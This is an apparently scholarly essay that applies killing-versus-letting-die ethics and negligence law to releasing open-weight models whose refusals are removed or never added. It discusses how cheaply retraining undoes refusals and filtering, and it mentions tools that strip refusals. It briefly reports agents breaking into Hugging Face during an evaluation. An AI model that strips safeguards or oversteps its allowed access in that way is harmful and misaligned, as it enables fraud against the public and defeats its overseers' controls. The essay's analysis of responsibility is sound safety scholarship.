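According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm thinks two features can make letting someone die more acceptable than killing. The victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and the alternative is for someone to interfere with the agent. For example, a patient on a respirator would already be dead without the hospital, so if the doctor switches it off, the patient loses only life that the hospital was giving him. Kamm adds that some killings share these features and are then morally equivalent to letting die.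 Her test is therefore useful even to people who disagree about whether an act is killing or letting die.

### The charge of circularity

McMahan looked for "empirical criteria" for telling killing from letting die. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, argue that moral judgments influenced the criteria he found. Many people say that a mother who does not feed her baby kills it. McMahan, Persson and Savulescu all think that she lets it die, and that people call this killing because it is so wrong. Persson and Savulescu suspect that McMahan makes the opposite mistake, calling some withdrawals of aid letting die because they seem permissible.

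Persson and Savulescu's evidence is a clarification in McMahan's later book, *The Ethics of Killing*. McMahan explains that aid can still require something from its provider even when no one has to do more work, if it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider. Persson and Savulescu reply that the resources that properly belong to someone are surely those he may rightfully use. If so, we called withdrawing aid letting die partly because it seemed justified, so we can't then argue that it is easier to justify because it is letting die.

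They propose a test that uses no moral terms. Roughly, you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision about it, for example because you were unconscious. On this test, the mother lets her baby die, but anyone who switches off a working respirator causes a death, whoever owns the machine. They also point out an odd result of McMahan's view. He accepts that a man who has bred fish in his aquarium lets them die when he takes them out. But if one fish from the sea has slipped in among them, his view implies that the man kills that fish and lets the others die when he empties the tank.

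Woollard has the best reply. She accepts that we need to know what belongs to whom, but denies that this is a fault, because on her view doing harm means intruding on what belongs to someone else. The argument is not circular either, because a person can act wrongly with his own property. If someone has a heart attack in front of you, you may be obliged to drive him to hospital, but the car is still yours. Similarly, a man who moves his net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat behaves appallingly, even if he merely allows a death.

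This answers the charge of circularity, but it helps less with safeguards, because people who disagree about a release may also disagree about whether the public has any claim on the model's refusals.

McMahan was unsure how much any of this matters. On the last page of his article, he asks whether the way someone acts on a single occasion could really matter more than a whole human life.

### Taking out one's own refusals

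McMahan's rule gives different results for different safeguards. External filters and monitoring use the company's staff and computers every day, so a company that stops monitoring its chatbot is withdrawing help that it is still giving. Trained refusals may be weak, but they are complete once training ends. They need no further work, and a downloaded copy uses none of the developer's resources.

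If a developer removes refusals from its model before anyone outside the company has used it, the developer passes McMahan's test, because the refusals are its own and have not yet stopped any swindler. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that if you write a cheque that would save someone's life and then tear it up, we can regard the writing and the tearing as one act, equivalent to never writing the cheque. In the same way, adding refusals and removing them before publication is equivalent to never adding them.

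Persson and Savulescu reject McMahan's classification but reach a similar conclusion. They think it absurd to say that we may not withdraw aid that we were free never to give. Their view is too simple when someone has come to rely on the aid. Suppose a woman on the roof would have waited for a ladder, but jumps because she sees the net. The firefighter may have been free to leave the net in his truck, but that doesn't entitle him to take it away once she has jumped. A developer is in a similar position if it tells schools that its chatbot refuses certain requests and then supplies a version that doesn't. But a developer misleads nobody if it removes the safeguards from an unpublished model and says that it has done so.

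In the usual case, a developer that removes refusals from its own model before publishing it does nothing worse than one that never adds them. Both may still be acting wrongly, since a developer with a duty to publish only a model with refusals breaks that duty either way.

Refusals also differ from the firefighter's net, which is a gift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jonathan Schaffer's observation that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. A gunman may own the whole gun, including that barrier, but nobody would say he merely stopped protecting his victim. The encyclopedia raises a similar worry about the man on the gallows. If the person who opens the trapdoor owns it, McMahan may have to say that this person only lets the man die.

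McMahan's 1993 article sets a condition that covers some of these cases. As Persson and Savulescu quote it, a person who withdraws aid lets the victim die only if he "is not causally responsible" for the victim's need for it. McMahan later relaxed the condition. Suppose you infect a man with a deadly disease, keep him alive by connecting him to your body, and then disconnect yourself. McMahan came to think that disconnecting only lets him die, but that you may still have killed him by infecting him. On either version, having provided the protection yourself does not excuse you from responsibility for a danger you created.

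The woman who loses her savings needed protection from this model only because the developer published it. But she already needed protection from the swindler, and the developer is not responsible for him. So the more dangerous the model made him, the more strongly the condition counts against the developer.

Kamm's two features are also missing. The woman did not depend on the developer's help to have her savings. If the developer had gone bankrupt before it trained the model, she would still have had them, unless the man had found another way to cheat her. No one would have to make the developer work for her either, since it could protect her from the model by not publishing it. Kamm's reasons for judging someone who lets a patient die less harshly therefore do not apply to the developer, whether it removed the refusals or never added any.

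The woman probably has no claim on the refusals. She did not pay for them and may never have heard of them, so they do not belong to her the way the car belongs to Victor. She might have a claim if the developer had promised her bank to keep them, or if the law required them. The philosopher Timothy Hall would naturally look to the law here. His paper *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources* (2008) puts denying people resources in a separate moral category, partly because a political society can decide how to distribute resources. But the woman can complain about the release without any claim on the refusals, because she has a claim to her savings and the developer supplied the means of taking them.

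### Stripping someone else's model

Under McMahan's rule, the modifier in the third-party-removal case does harm, like the enemy who removes the net. Someone else provided the refusals, and they were already working without further action from the developer.

Someone who removes a developer's safeguard might reply that the developer let him do it, since anyone may change an open-weight model. McMahan accepts that one person can withdraw aid on another's behalf. For example, a doctor may disconnect a patient from someone whose body is keeping him alive, if that person asks her to. But a developer who lets people change a model has not asked them to make it less safe, just as a landlord who lets his tenants redecorate has not asked them to take down the smoke alarm.

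The modifier has a better defence if Woollard is right that ownership is what matters. The copy on his disk is presumably his, at least in the sense in which a borrowed car is Bob's. If he removes its refusals, he removes a barrier of his own, which on her account is at most allowing harm. This seems right for a copy he keeps to himself. A researcher who strips a model of its refusals on a private machine and deletes it a week later has taken nothing from the woman. But this defence does not excuse the modifier for republishing the model, which put it in the swindler's hands.

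The developer's permission may settle whether the modifier has wronged the developer, but it does little to answer the woman's complaint. If the developer had asked the modifier to remove the model's safeguards, she would have lost just as much money, and she would have had a complaint against both of them.

### When the safeguarded version stays available

McMahan's comparison of the firefighter and the enemy assumes that somebody removes a barrier, but in most releases nobody does. When a modifier republishes a stripped model, the developer's version usually stays on the hosting site, and it will still refuse if the swindler asks it for a letter in the name of the woman's bank. The same is true when a developer publishes a stripped version of its own model alongside the original.

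Suppose a chemist keeps a poison in a locked cabinet. A customer who is entitled to buy some pours it into jars and leaves them in the street for anyone to take. We would blame the customer for handing out poison, but it would be strange to accuse him of breaking the lock, because the chemist's cabinet is still locked.

The difficulty also affects the view that these releases enable harm, if we define enabling strictly. In *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, Rickless (2011) defines enabling as withdrawing an obstacle that would have prevented the harm if left in place. The refusals in the original model are still in place, but they do not prevent the fraud because the man uses the other copy. We can still say that the publisher enabled the fraud by supplying the means, but this differs from enabling harm by moving a net.

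It is reasonable to say that the real barrier was the lack of any capable model without refusals, and that the stripped copy removed it, but counting this lack as a barrier makes McMahan's rule far too strict. On his rule, a person merely allows harm only when he withdraws protection that he provided himself. Nobody in particular provided the lack of such models, so everyone who ended it would be doing harm, as would the first shopkeeper to sell crowbars in a town whose burglars had none. The stripped copy also removes this barrier only if such models are scarce, and stripped models are already common, though perhaps none is as capable as the newest models.

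In some cases a publisher does remove a barrier. A company might switch off the refusals in a chatbot that people already use, or a host might replace a model file with a version stripped of its safeguards and keep the same name. McMahan's questions then apply much as he intended, and it matters who provided the refusals and who was relying on them.

In ordinary releases, removing someone else's safeguard does not in itself make a modifier worse than a developer. Suppose a swindler can choose among three equally capable models that will all write his fraudulent letters. One developer never trained its model to refuse, another removed its own model's refusals, and a modifier removed the refusals from a third model that someone else had developed. The swindler gets the same help from each, and his victim has the same complaint against whoever published the one he used. Her complaint doesn't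 depend on whether the model ever had a safeguard, so it doesn't matter that the original version of the third model is still available. Kamm's point is also unaffected, because the victim had her savings without help from any of the publishers.

Only the modifier's knowledge, his intentions or the difference his version made could make him more blameworthy than the developers. He may even have a partial defence on the last of these, since he removed only the refusals, while the developer who never added safeguards also supplied the model's abilities. That defence is weak if the safeguarded original was of little use to swindlers, because then his change made the model useful to them.

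We can still learn something about a developer from how its model came to lack refusals. If the developer never added any, it may say that it did not think of them or could not afford the work, but it can't say either if it trained the model to refuse and then removed the refusals.

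## Deciding when leaving a safeguard out is blameworthy

A developer that never trained its model to refuse harmful requests may say that nobody thought of it or that there was no money for it. It needs such an excuse only if it had a duty to provide refusals. Even then, many people would judge it more gently than a developer that removed refusals from its own model, because they feel that leaving something out is a milder fault than taking it away.

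### Smith, Jones and two developers

James Rachels challenges the feeling that killing is worse than letting die with a story in which Smith drowns his cousin in the bath and Jones lets his own cousin drown. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that the cases are exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and that Jones behaves no better than Smith. If both premises are true, then when typical killings are worse than typical failures to save someone, something other than the difference between killing and letting die must explain why.

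We can imagine a similar pair of developers, both of whom want swindlers as customers. One removes the refusals from its model before publishing it. The other plans to do the same, but is pleased to find that its engineers never added any. The second developer seems no better than the first, even though it removed nothing.

Scott Hill denies that Rachels's cases are exactly alike. Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith could not merely let him die, because the boy was in no danger until Smith arrived. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin drowning and kills him, although he need only wait for him to die. He thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. In the equivalent AI case, a developer finds that its model already writes fraudulent letters but trains it on a few thousand more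 anyway. That does seem worse than publishing the model as it is. But a man who kills when he could get the same result by waiting also seems unusually eager to kill, so our judgment of Hill's case may reflect the man's character more than his act.

Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. She thinks it might be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the boy back to life. If she is right, Smith owes more than Jones even if the two are equally wicked. The Americans who read about John and the rolling cart similarly thought he owed less compensation for knowingly failing to stop the cart than for knowingly pushing it. This distinction would reduce what a rival firm owes if it noticed the frauds and kept quiet, but it would do so much less for the developer in the never-added case, because that developer published the model.

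Shelly Kagan raises the most damaging objection, that nothing general follows from a single pair of cases. Rachels has to assume that if a feature of an act ever matters, it matters in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. That would be true if we judged an act by adding up the separate contributions of its features, but Kagan asks why we should add them rather than, say, multiply them. If they multiply, a feature can make no difference in one case and a great deal in another. He also points out that someone could start with a pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die and use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. The mountain road cases are such a pair, since the rescue worker may drive past the trapped man but may not push the boulder onto him.

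Rachels showed that an omission can be as bad as an act, but not that it always is. A developer that never added a safeguard may therefore be blameworthy even though it only left something out, but comparing it to Jones, who let his cousin drown, doesn't prove that it is.

Warren Quinn distinguishes how much justification an act needs from how bad the act is without one, which explains how our judgments of both the bath and the mountain road can be right. Once a justification fails, he thinks, blame depends "very much more on motive and expected harm" than on how strong the justification had to be. Suppose a small charity publishes a model that speaks a minority language, and leaves out refusals because they would have used up the money for the language work. That might justify the risk of making a few frauds easier, though it would not justify committing them. If the charity had plenty of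 money and its staff just found adding refusals dull, it has no justification. The fact that it only left something out does not then reduce its blame, which depends on what it wanted and how much harm it should have expected.

### How a missing safeguard can make someone responsible

On the best-known theories of causation, a model's lack of refusals can cause a fraud, though a developer might object that refusals that never existed cannot cause anything. Houseplants, for example, die because nobody waters them. On a counterfactual theory, roughly, the failure to water the plants caused their death if they would have lived had someone watered them. John Mackie's theory treats a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the effect, even if another set could have produced it too. The lack of water passes both tests. So does the lack of refusals, provided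 that the swindler would have failed with a model that refused him.

On these theories, however, too many omissions count as causes. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, calls this the Queen of England problem. If I promised to water a plant and did not, my failure caused its death. But the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so her failure seems to be a cause as well. Similarly, the fraud would not have happened if an engineer from some other company had trained the model to refuse. The natural way to distinguish my failure from the Queen's is by my promise. So to decide who is responsible for a missing safeguard, we need to know whose job it was to add it.

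Sartorio also argues that a person can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it by any act or omission. In one example, a dangerous chemical is leaking at a plant, which will explode unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Both are in charge of preventing accidents, and neither can reach the other in time. Each decides to keep reading his magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, a machine controls one of the buttons and that button jams, so the only worker could not have prevented the explosion by pressing his.

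She thinks the worker did not cause the explosion in the second version. If he did, someone who stays on the beach causes a child's drowning even when sharks would have stopped any rescue, and by the same reasoning every omission ends up causing everything that follows it. But whether a person or a machine controls the other button can't affect what the worker's own omission causes, so he did not cause the explosion in the first version either. Yet he must be responsible for it in that version. Otherwise his colleague could be excused in the same way, and neither would be responsible for a disaster that happened only because both behaved badly.

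Sartorio's solution is that the workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion. That failure occurs whenever at least one button is not pressed. Each worker is responsible for the joint failure, and through it for the explosion. In general, she says, to be responsible for an outcome we must be responsible for something that caused it, which need not be our own act or omission.

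Developers and hosts can be in the same position as the two workers. Suppose a fraud would have failed only if the developer had trained its model to refuse and the host had taken down copies with the refusals removed, but neither did so. The developer says that training the model to refuse would have been useless when the host allowed stripped copies, and the host says there was no point in policing copies of a model that never refused. If both had a duty to act, both are responsible for the fraud on Sartorio's argument.

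The jammed button case is more like that of a developer that leaves out refusals without knowing that no available technique would have made them work. That developer may not be responsible for the fraud, but it is still to blame for not trying, just as the worker is equally to blame for reading his magazine whether or not the other button jams.

### Where a duty to safeguard comes from

A visitor who had wandered into the control room would not be responsible for the explosion in the way the workers are. The workers' duty comes from their job, which is one of several ways a person can acquire a duty to prevent harm.

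For model releases, the most important source of duty is having created the risk. Someone who digs a pit beside a footpath has to fence it, whereas a walker who notices the pit need at most warn people. This duty does not depend on a promise, a profession or a law, so it applies to a student who publishes a model as much as to a large company. It also applies to someone who releases a modified version of a model, even if they had no part in training the original. It does not apply to a researcher who keeps an unsafeguarded model on a private machine, because other people can't access it.

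A professional role can create a duty for people who did not create the risk. An engineer who skips refusal training but has no say over publication did not release the model, but if safety was her job, she has failed to do it. Companies also help to define their own roles by what they announce. At least 12 had published safety frameworks by November 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. These frameworks describe the tests and precautions that companies intend to adopt as their models improve. A company that publishes one and then skips the precautions would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to take them.

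Common practice among developers matters because it is evidence of what is feasible and because other people come to rely on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) describes filtering the training data as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. For instance, the Chinese company Moonshot reportedly cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

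But a practice can be common and still poorly documented. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing before release what the model could do after hostile retraining.

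A developer can't escape blame just by showing that it did what other developers do. The American judge Learned Hand applied the same principle in a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

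When a safeguard is cheap, a person who already has a duty to add it loses the usual excuse that it would be too expensive. The low cost doesn't create the duty by itself, since we don't have to do every cheap thing that would help somebody. The more selective filter that O'Brien and colleagues built used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training the model. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, which would cost roughly 11,500 dollars at the hourly price Maiwald and colleagues assume for the same type of chip.

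Filtering has drawbacks beyond the expense of computing. Casper and colleagues note that this filter discarded many harmless documents, and that a developer may not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, when it might have to start again. A model trained without material on hacking may also lack some of the programming skill that customers want.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

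In another case about a barge, in 1947, Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. Someone is negligent if he fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. P × L is the expected harm. A model safeguard rarely prevents all of it, so we should compare the safeguard's burden with the share of the expected harm it prevents.

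Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that has a one in ten chance of leading to frauds worth 10 million dollars, so the expected harm is 1 million dollars. Adding refusals would cost 200,000 dollars, so they are worth adding if they avert more than 20 percent of that harm. On this test, the developer is negligent to leave them out if they would avert 30 percent of the harm, which would save 300,000 dollars, but not if they would avert only 10 percent, which would save 100,000 dollars.

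Whether it is blameworthy to leave out refusals can depend on how well they last. For example, they might prevent 60 percent of the harm if nobody could get round them, but less if people can.

| | Longer-lasting refusals | Short-lived refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm averted if nobody gets round them | 60% | 60% |
| Share of that protection that survives | One-half | One-sixth |
| Harm averted in practice | 30%, or $300,000 | 10%, or $100,000 |
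| Cost | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Worth adding? | Yes | No |

Whether a safeguard is worth adding also depends heavily on the expected harm, which nobody can estimate precisely. If the expected harm were 5 million dollars, a 200,000-dollar safeguard would be worth adding even if it averted only 5 percent of it, or 250,000 dollars. If the expected harm were 50,000 dollars, the same safeguard would cost too much even if it worked perfectly. A developer that fears a catastrophe therefore has reason to add even a fairly ineffective safeguard, while a hobbyist with a weak model may have no reason to add an expensive one.

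This test has two weaknesses as a guide to blame. First, it gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it, although the developer would be spending its own money to avoid a danger it created, while the woman would be losing savings she never agreed to risk. Anyone who thinks she has a right against such harm will want the developer to spend more than the formula requires. Second, the test assesses only the decision to omit the safeguard, not the decision to release the model. If the refusals avert only 10 percent of the harm, the developer may be right not to pay for them, but it must still justify releasing a model with an expected harm of 1 million dollars. A developer that releases a model knowing the risk is unjustified is reckless rather than merely negligent.

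California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards made an attack by the company's AI agents foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face in July during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The suit does not concern a model release. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the precautions it could have taken included watching them and shutting them down. An open-weight developer can do neither once people have downloaded its model, so even a ruling against OpenAI would not settle what such a developer owes.

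### How long safeguards last

Researchers test how durable a safeguard is by retraining the model and seeing how soon the unwanted behaviour or knowledge returns. They often measure this in training steps, each of which is one small adjustment to the model's weights.

Safeguards that developers add after the main training, such as refusals, hold up poorly against retraining. Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders tested these safeguards, even the best lasted only several hundred steps, although their inventors often report that they survive retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The finding includes safeguards designed to resist tampering. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues say that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse techniques for making a model "unlearn" something.

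Filtering dangerous material out of training data provides longer-lasting protection than adding safeguards later. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological weapons removed. They then tested the models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In the more demanding version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their knowledge of other subjects did not suffer. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the tenfold figure, and Maiwald and colleagues cite a separate study by Rathi and Radford that also found a very large advantage.

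O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their models on harmless text unrelated to biology. This quickly undid the safeguards they had added after training but did not bring back the knowledge they had filtered out. So someone who adapts a model for a library or a law firm may weaken some of its safeguards without meaning to.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that ten thousand steps of retraining would cost about 50 dollars for someone who already has the right text and knows how to use it. Undoing the filter completely may cost more, because O'Brien has said that the filtered models still did much worse than the unfiltered one after this retraining. But most criminals could afford even ten times the 50 dollars.

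Maiwald and colleagues then ran their own test on protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences as language models learn patterns in text. They trained models of five sizes without proteins from viruses. This made the larger models noticeably worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at other tasks. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability and cost no more than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. However, the team trained only one model of each kind, and they measured skill with viral proteins rather than anyone's ability to do harm.

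Another limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if a user supplies it, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their filtered models passages containing the answers. At the time, they thought this would be little help to a wrongdoer, who could search for the same passages himself. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind, because AI agents now help him greatly even with programming he already knows how to do. He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and that his own paper was too optimistic about it.

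Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers also cannot filter out a model's ability to write scam letters, so they have to rely on refusals to prevent this, and refusals are the least durable kind of safeguard.

### What a developer owes when its safeguard will not last

A developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests, then publishes it knowing that others will strip the refusals, might say that it has done its duty and that the rest is up to other people. A developer that never added refusals might cite the same evidence that they can be stripped, and say that adding them would have been pointless.

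The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove a safeguard, so refusals will stop some of them. The value of refusals depends on how many they stop. The 50-dollar estimate can overstate the obstacle, because once one person has stripped a model and republished it, everyone else can get the stripped version for free. Refusals therefore protect the public best when few people know about the stripped copies or when hosts take them down. A developer that skips refusals has to show that, even under those conditions, they would have averted too little harm to justify their cost. That will be very hard to show if refusals would have cost the developer a few thousand dollars rather than 200,000.

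The developer that added refusals has a better record, but perhaps only slightly better. In the illustrative figures, its short-lived refusals avert 100,000 dollars of an expected 1 million dollars in harm. It deserves credit for that but still has to justify publishing a model with an expected harm of 900,000 dollars. A man who puts a low gate around his swimming pool has done more than a neighbour with no gate, but if he has watched the local children climb over it, he can't decide how deep to fill the pool as though the gate would keep them out.

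A developer should therefore judge its model largely as it will be once someone has removed the safeguards. Refusals are a useful addition to a model that would be acceptable to release without them, but refusals that the developer expects to fail can't make an otherwise unacceptable release acceptable. This is also why it is useful to test a model after hostile retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The company reported that the retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. If that is right, it is a much better defence of the release than the refusals, because it holds even if someone removes them.

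The developer must also choose sensibly among the safeguards it has. If its model could help someone make a biological weapon, relying on refusals alone is a poor choice when the developer could also filter the training data. A wrongdoer would then need suitable text, some skill and a little money to restore the filtered knowledge, and the expected harm is so large that even a modest obstacle is valuable. A developer that cannot find a lasting safeguard is not negligent for failing to use one. But it can still decide not to publish the model, unlike Sartorio's worker, who arrived when the chemical was already leaking.

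A developer that knows its model's refusals are weak has a duty to say so. If it advertises them as robust, a hosting platform may see no need to look for copies with the refusals removed, and a company that builds the model into a product may not add its own filters. Both might have taken more care if the developer had openly released the model without any refusals.

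## Weighing what the releaser intended, foresaw or ignored

Removing a model's refusals is always deliberate, but this does not by itself show that the publisher intended the harm that followed, as critics of the release may be inclined to say. A publisher might intend to remove the safeguard, to have a model that answers every request, or to cause the harm. Deliberate removal proves the first intention and is good evidence of the second, because most people have no other reason to remove refusals.

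One way to tell these intentions apart is to ask what would have disappointed the publisher. A historian removes a model's safeguards because it keeps refusing to translate wartime propaganda, and then shares it with other historians. She would be disappointed if the new version still refused, but not if nobody ever used it to cheat a pensioner. A swindler who publishes the same model for his accomplices would be disappointed if nobody lost any money.

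*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that removes refusals from models. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann said. "That's it." This describes the second intention. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, he objects that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, and he regards criminal use as a consequence of AI models being tools. By his own account, he wants models to answer everything and knows that some criminals will benefit, though nothing he said suggests that he wants them to. But "that's it" leaves out the harm he foresees, which he still has to justify.

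Stokel-Walker also spoke to Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped lay the scientific foundations for removing refusals. Arditi said he felt "a bit torn" about such models. Research like his can involve the first intention without the other two, since a scientist may remove a model's refusals just to find out how they work.

### Five grades of fault

A publisher who intended no harm may still be at fault for how he treated the risk. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, ranks four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Lawyers often add wilful blindness, which courts tend to treat as a substitute for knowledge. Each publisher in the table releases a model that will write the swindler's letters.

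| Grade | What it means | A releaser at fault in this way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Wanting the harm, as a goal or as a means to one | A member of a fraud gang publishes a model so that the gang can cheat more people |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the harm without wanting it | A man has seen swindlers use his last three models and expects them to use this one, but he only wants a high download count |
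| Wilful blindness | Strongly suspecting the truth and taking steps not to learn it | A company suspects that a test would show its model to be excellent at fraud, so it cancels the test |
| Recklessness | Knowingly taking an unjustified risk | An engineer thinks there is a fair chance of fraud and publishes anyway, to impress her friends |
| Negligence | Failing to notice or guard against a risk one should have | A student publishes a fluent model, and it never occurs to him that anyone might use it to deceive people |

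Wilful blindness is easily confused with carelessness. The United States Supreme Court distinguished them in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A company had copied a rival's fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The court said that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and deliberately avoid learning of it. A developer that skips a test because it has run out of money is not wilfully blind, though it may be negligent.

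The line between knowledge and recklessness is harder to draw when anyone can download a model. Suppose one downloader in 500 will use it for fraud. If the publisher gave the model to a single stranger, the risk of fraud would be 0.2 percent. With 1,000 downloads, the publisher should expect about two people to use it for fraud, and the chance of at least one is 86 percent. With 10,000 downloads, the expected number is 20, and at least one is practically certain. The publisher then knows that somebody will use the model for fraud, without knowing which downloaders will.

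A publisher should decide whether to release a model based on the total risk, because he makes that decision once for everyone. But knowing that some stranger will misuse the model reflects less on his character than knowing that a particular customer plans to. Engineers who build a motorway know that people will die on it, and we do not think of them as killers. We ask whether the road was worth building and whether they made it reasonably safe. A publisher who is certain that some stranger will misuse his model should answer the same questions about its release.

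### What a releaser should have foreseen

The negligent student says that fraud never crossed his mind. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) deny that this is enough to clear him. They write about civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict, and argue that the people who make an AI system are responsible for any reasonably foreseeable use of it, even one they did not foresee. They imagine a machine that kills a random person if you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you have never heard of the machine, you are not to blame for the death your breathing causes. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

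One of Trusilo and Danks's real examples is an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. The defence company Palantir used a version of it to demonstrate a battlefield assistant, although Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed it for war. They think developers in this position have some responsibility at first sight, but may be able to discharge it by taking steps to make the foreseeable use less likely. They recommend testing a system's capabilities from several perspectives, watermarking the weights, and monitoring and reporting uses in conflict. An open-weight developer can do only the first two.

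Trusilo and Danks consider the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers. They answer that AI is different because it can strengthen so many other technologies, which makes its use in conflict easy to foresee. This reasoning is too broad, because it would also blame the makers of a spelling checker, who could easily foresee that a tool useful to almost everybody would improve some fraudulent letters. Blame should depend more on how specific, likely and serious the foreseeable danger was, since a releaser who can foresee only that a few users will be malicious knows very little about the model itself.

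Publishers of capable stripped models can foresee much more than that. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, says that their malicious use is increasing. WYSU describes a cybercrime forum member who wanted an AI model to help with scam calls and was recommended Weidmann's program. In a pilot comparison reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on open-weight models whose refusals had been removed. Someone who published a weak stripped model a few years ago may sincerely not have expected trouble, but that excuse is no longer plausible for someone who publishes a powerful one.

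Good intentions don't excuse a publisher when misuse is easy to foresee. In Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas discusses experiments that help viruses spread. She thinks it is not enough for the scientists to say that they intended no misuse and that securing the materials is someone else's job. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, suggests asking who was in a position to notice a risk, and what they were able and willing to do about it.

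Someone who removes a model's refusals usually checks the result by sending it harmful requests and seeing whether it answers them. One uploader whom Stokel-Walker describes advertised that a model had refused just 7.5 percent of harmful requests in testing. Someone who has run that test can't claim that he never thought of harmful requests. A developer that never added refusals could plausibly be accused of negligence, but that is rarely the right charge against a person who removed them. If he is at fault, it is probably for recklessness or something worse.

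### Helping a criminal recklessly

A driver who recklessly kills someone can be guilty of manslaughter. But under English and American law, a person who helps with somebody else's crime is generally an accomplice only if they intended to help, although some courts count knowledge as intention. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, asks why recklessness should be enough for manslaughter but generally not for complicity.

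In one of Kadish's examples, a man who is ill in bed needs some papers from his employer's safe. He gives the combination to a career burglar, the most convenient person to send, and accepts the risk that the burglar will go back later for the money. The burglar does go back, but the sick man does not share his guilt because he did not intend the burglary. Kadish says the sick man's fault is risking a burglary by someone else, not taking part in one. Similarly, a publisher who recklessly supplies a swindler is to blame for risking other people's savings but is not a swindler himself.

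Kadish also discusses a father who gives his irresponsible son the car keys to fetch petrol, knowing that the boy may go for a joyride. The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought the father could not be an accomplice to reckless driving, because he had merely failed to prevent it and had been reckless about keys, not about driving. Kadish replies that lending the car provides the means of committing the offence, and that father and son both took an unjustified risk with the lives of other road users. He accepts that the father is less blameworthy than the son, but thinks this is a reason to give him a lighter sentence, not to clear him.

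If the law punished every kind of reckless help with a crime, taxi drivers might have to question their passengers. Kadish thinks the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness would largely prevent this. Under that definition, a person is reckless only if he consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A taxi driver with a vague suspicion about his passenger does not meet this standard, and neither does a publisher with a vague idea that someone might misuse his model.

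Kadish also points out that harm becomes less likely with each additional person who has to choose to bring it about. In the removable-safeguard case, a modifier must strip out the safeguards before a swindler can use the model. But one modifier can supply every swindler, so for a popular model this extra step may hardly reduce the risk or the developer's responsibility.

An open release also falls into a gap that Kadish noticed in New York's criminal facilitation law. The law covers someone who provides the means for a crime while "believing it probable" that he is helping a person who intends to commit one. It does not cover a police officer who leaves a loaded gun in a schoolyard, because he has no particular person in mind. That does not make his recklessness less serious, and the same is true of someone who offers a dangerous model to anyone on the internet.

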